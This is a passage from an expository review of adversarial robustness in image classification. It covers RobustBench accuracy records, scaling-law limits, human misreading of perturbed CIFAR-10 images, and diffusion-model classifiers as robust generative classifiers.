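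This weakens one argument that vulnerability is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a robust classifier exists. The search ignores labels, so it may return, for example, a set of unusually bright images, and no sensible classifier would misclassify images just because they are bright. Zhang and Evans (2022), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, found that good networks err mostly on images whose labels people disagree about. They restricted the search to sets of such images, which gives a less optimistic estimate.

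### The best trained networks

If the attacks have found nearly all of a network's errors, its robust accuracy is also a lower limit on what the best possible classifier can achieve. The table gives the highest figures for the two most common ℓ∞ benchmarks. The ImageNet network comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the last column comes from Bunzel.

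| Benchmark | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Best ordinary accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

Both records date from 2024, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest networks on RobustBench were also from that year. Bunzel credits the CIFAR-10 record to a different network, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but RobustBench also lists a stronger attack that lowers this to 73.10%. Other entries have fallen further, one from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leaderboard's best ImageNet network, at 62.12%, uses the same add-on as the network that fell to 73.10%, so its figure may also be too high.

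Adversarial training still reduces accuracy. The robust networks in Bunzel's review are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. But these losses come from current methods and may be larger than necessary.

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimal classifier for real images is robust. Their smallest network, trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, reached 73.0% ordinary accuracy and 52.5% robust accuracy against a simpler attack. A larger network, trained on more than a billion images from the web, reached 83.3% and 68.2%. Both accuracies rose, so the smaller network was still far from any unavoidable trade-off between them. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

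For CIFAR-10, an earlier study predicted a plateau. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large both become. In their version, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

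With perfect artificial images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Training their best network, the one in the table, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time busy for about 3,000 years. The prediction therefore extends the curve to about a billion times more computation than the data cover, and it applies to one network design and one training method. It is weak evidence about the optimal classifier, which doesn't depend on the design or the training method.

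Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason why networks fall so far short. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images have a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of the same class. A set that extends in so many directions comes close to almost every point in the input space, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

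Such noise images almost never occur in natural data, so they lie in the empty regions where ordinary error does not determine the answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference between networks and people because it includes everything a network accepts but only natural photographs for people. A person would still recognise a cat after a faint change in any of the 3,072 coordinates, so the set of images that people call cats also extends in every direction, though not very far in most.

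### Images that people also misread

People are the closest thing to a reference classifier for photographs, and researchers usually assume that perturbations of 8/255 don't affect human judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in a small study, showing people attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". Since the network failed on about 26% of the test images, more than a third of its failures may be on images that people misread too.

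Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212 between the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels. But a change of 0.031, about a seventh of that distance, can be enough to make people reject the original label. The gap between sampled images is therefore much larger than the distance from a photograph to one that people would label differently.

If human judgement determines the most probable label, the optimal classifier should also change its answer on these images. Its robust error at 8/255 would be at least about 10%, possibly more, since the attacks targeted a network rather than people. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, none of these changes would count as errors, because the reference classifier changes its answer too. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid and argue that attacks should not be allowed to produce them.

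The 10% comes from a small study of thumbnails, in which even unaltered objects can be hard to recognise. The figure also depends on which network was attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on adversarially trained networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, presumably because robust networks rely more on features that people can see.

Robust networks and people still disagree about many images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice predicted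 a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

On each picture the two networks gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person, and the average over the networks had to be 50%. The result near 50% still shows that no network was consistently closer to people than its rivals. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

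Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories. Robust networks are therefore an imperfect guide to the optimal classifier, at least for unusual images. But natural photographs rarely resemble these artificial mixtures, so a network could do badly on all the mixtures and still have almost the lowest possible ordinary error.

### Classifiers that estimate the class densities

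A generative classifier estimates the density of each class and applies Bayes' theorem, whereas most networks learn to predict a label directly. The Bayes-optimal classifier applies the same theorem to the true densities, so if it is robust for photographs, a good enough generative classifier should be too.

In early work, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained generative classifiers that were robust on handwritten digits but not at all robust on CIFAR-10 (*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, 2020). Their density models were much weaker than diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and now produce very realistic ones.

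A diffusion model can serve as a classifier because it removes noise best when given the correct class. One adds random noise to the input, has the model predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. This error approximates the negative log density of the input under that label, up to a constant. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* and reported a robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. This accuracy is slightly above that of the best network on RobustBench, even though the diffusion model had no adversarial training.

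Before classifying an input, the method moves it a short way towards higher estimated density, a step the Bayes-optimal rule doesn't have. This can undo part of an attack, much as the nearest-data rule assigns a point in an empty region to the class with the closest data. The result suggests that good density estimates help, but it doesn't measure the robustness of the Bayes-optimal rule without this step.

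Diffusion models are also hard to attack well, because their output depends on random noise and an attacker has to average over many draws to find a useful direction. Weak attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is. This happened with diffusion-based purification, a related defence that cleans an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, brought it below 50% with an attack better suited to the defence.

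A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues analysed a version that classifies noisy copies of the input, and proved robustness for over 80% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. No future attack can lower these figures, but both budgets are far smaller than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows ℓ2 distances of up to 1.74.

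A perfect density model with the correct class shares gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, so it need not be robust. If one class of photographs hardly varies in some directions while another does, as with the Gaussian classes with unequal spread, better density estimates could make a classifier more fragile by letting it use those directions.

A nearly perfect model can also have weaknesses that the optimal classifier lacks. Suppose its estimate for one class is 99.9% the true density and 0.1% some arbitrary other distribution. Its average log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is then at most 0.001 below that of the true density. No realistic test would detect this difference, because the total for a CIFAR-10 image is in the thousands. But where the true densities of all the classes are tiny, the arbitrary part can determine the predicted class, and an attacker may need only a small perturbation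 to move an image there.
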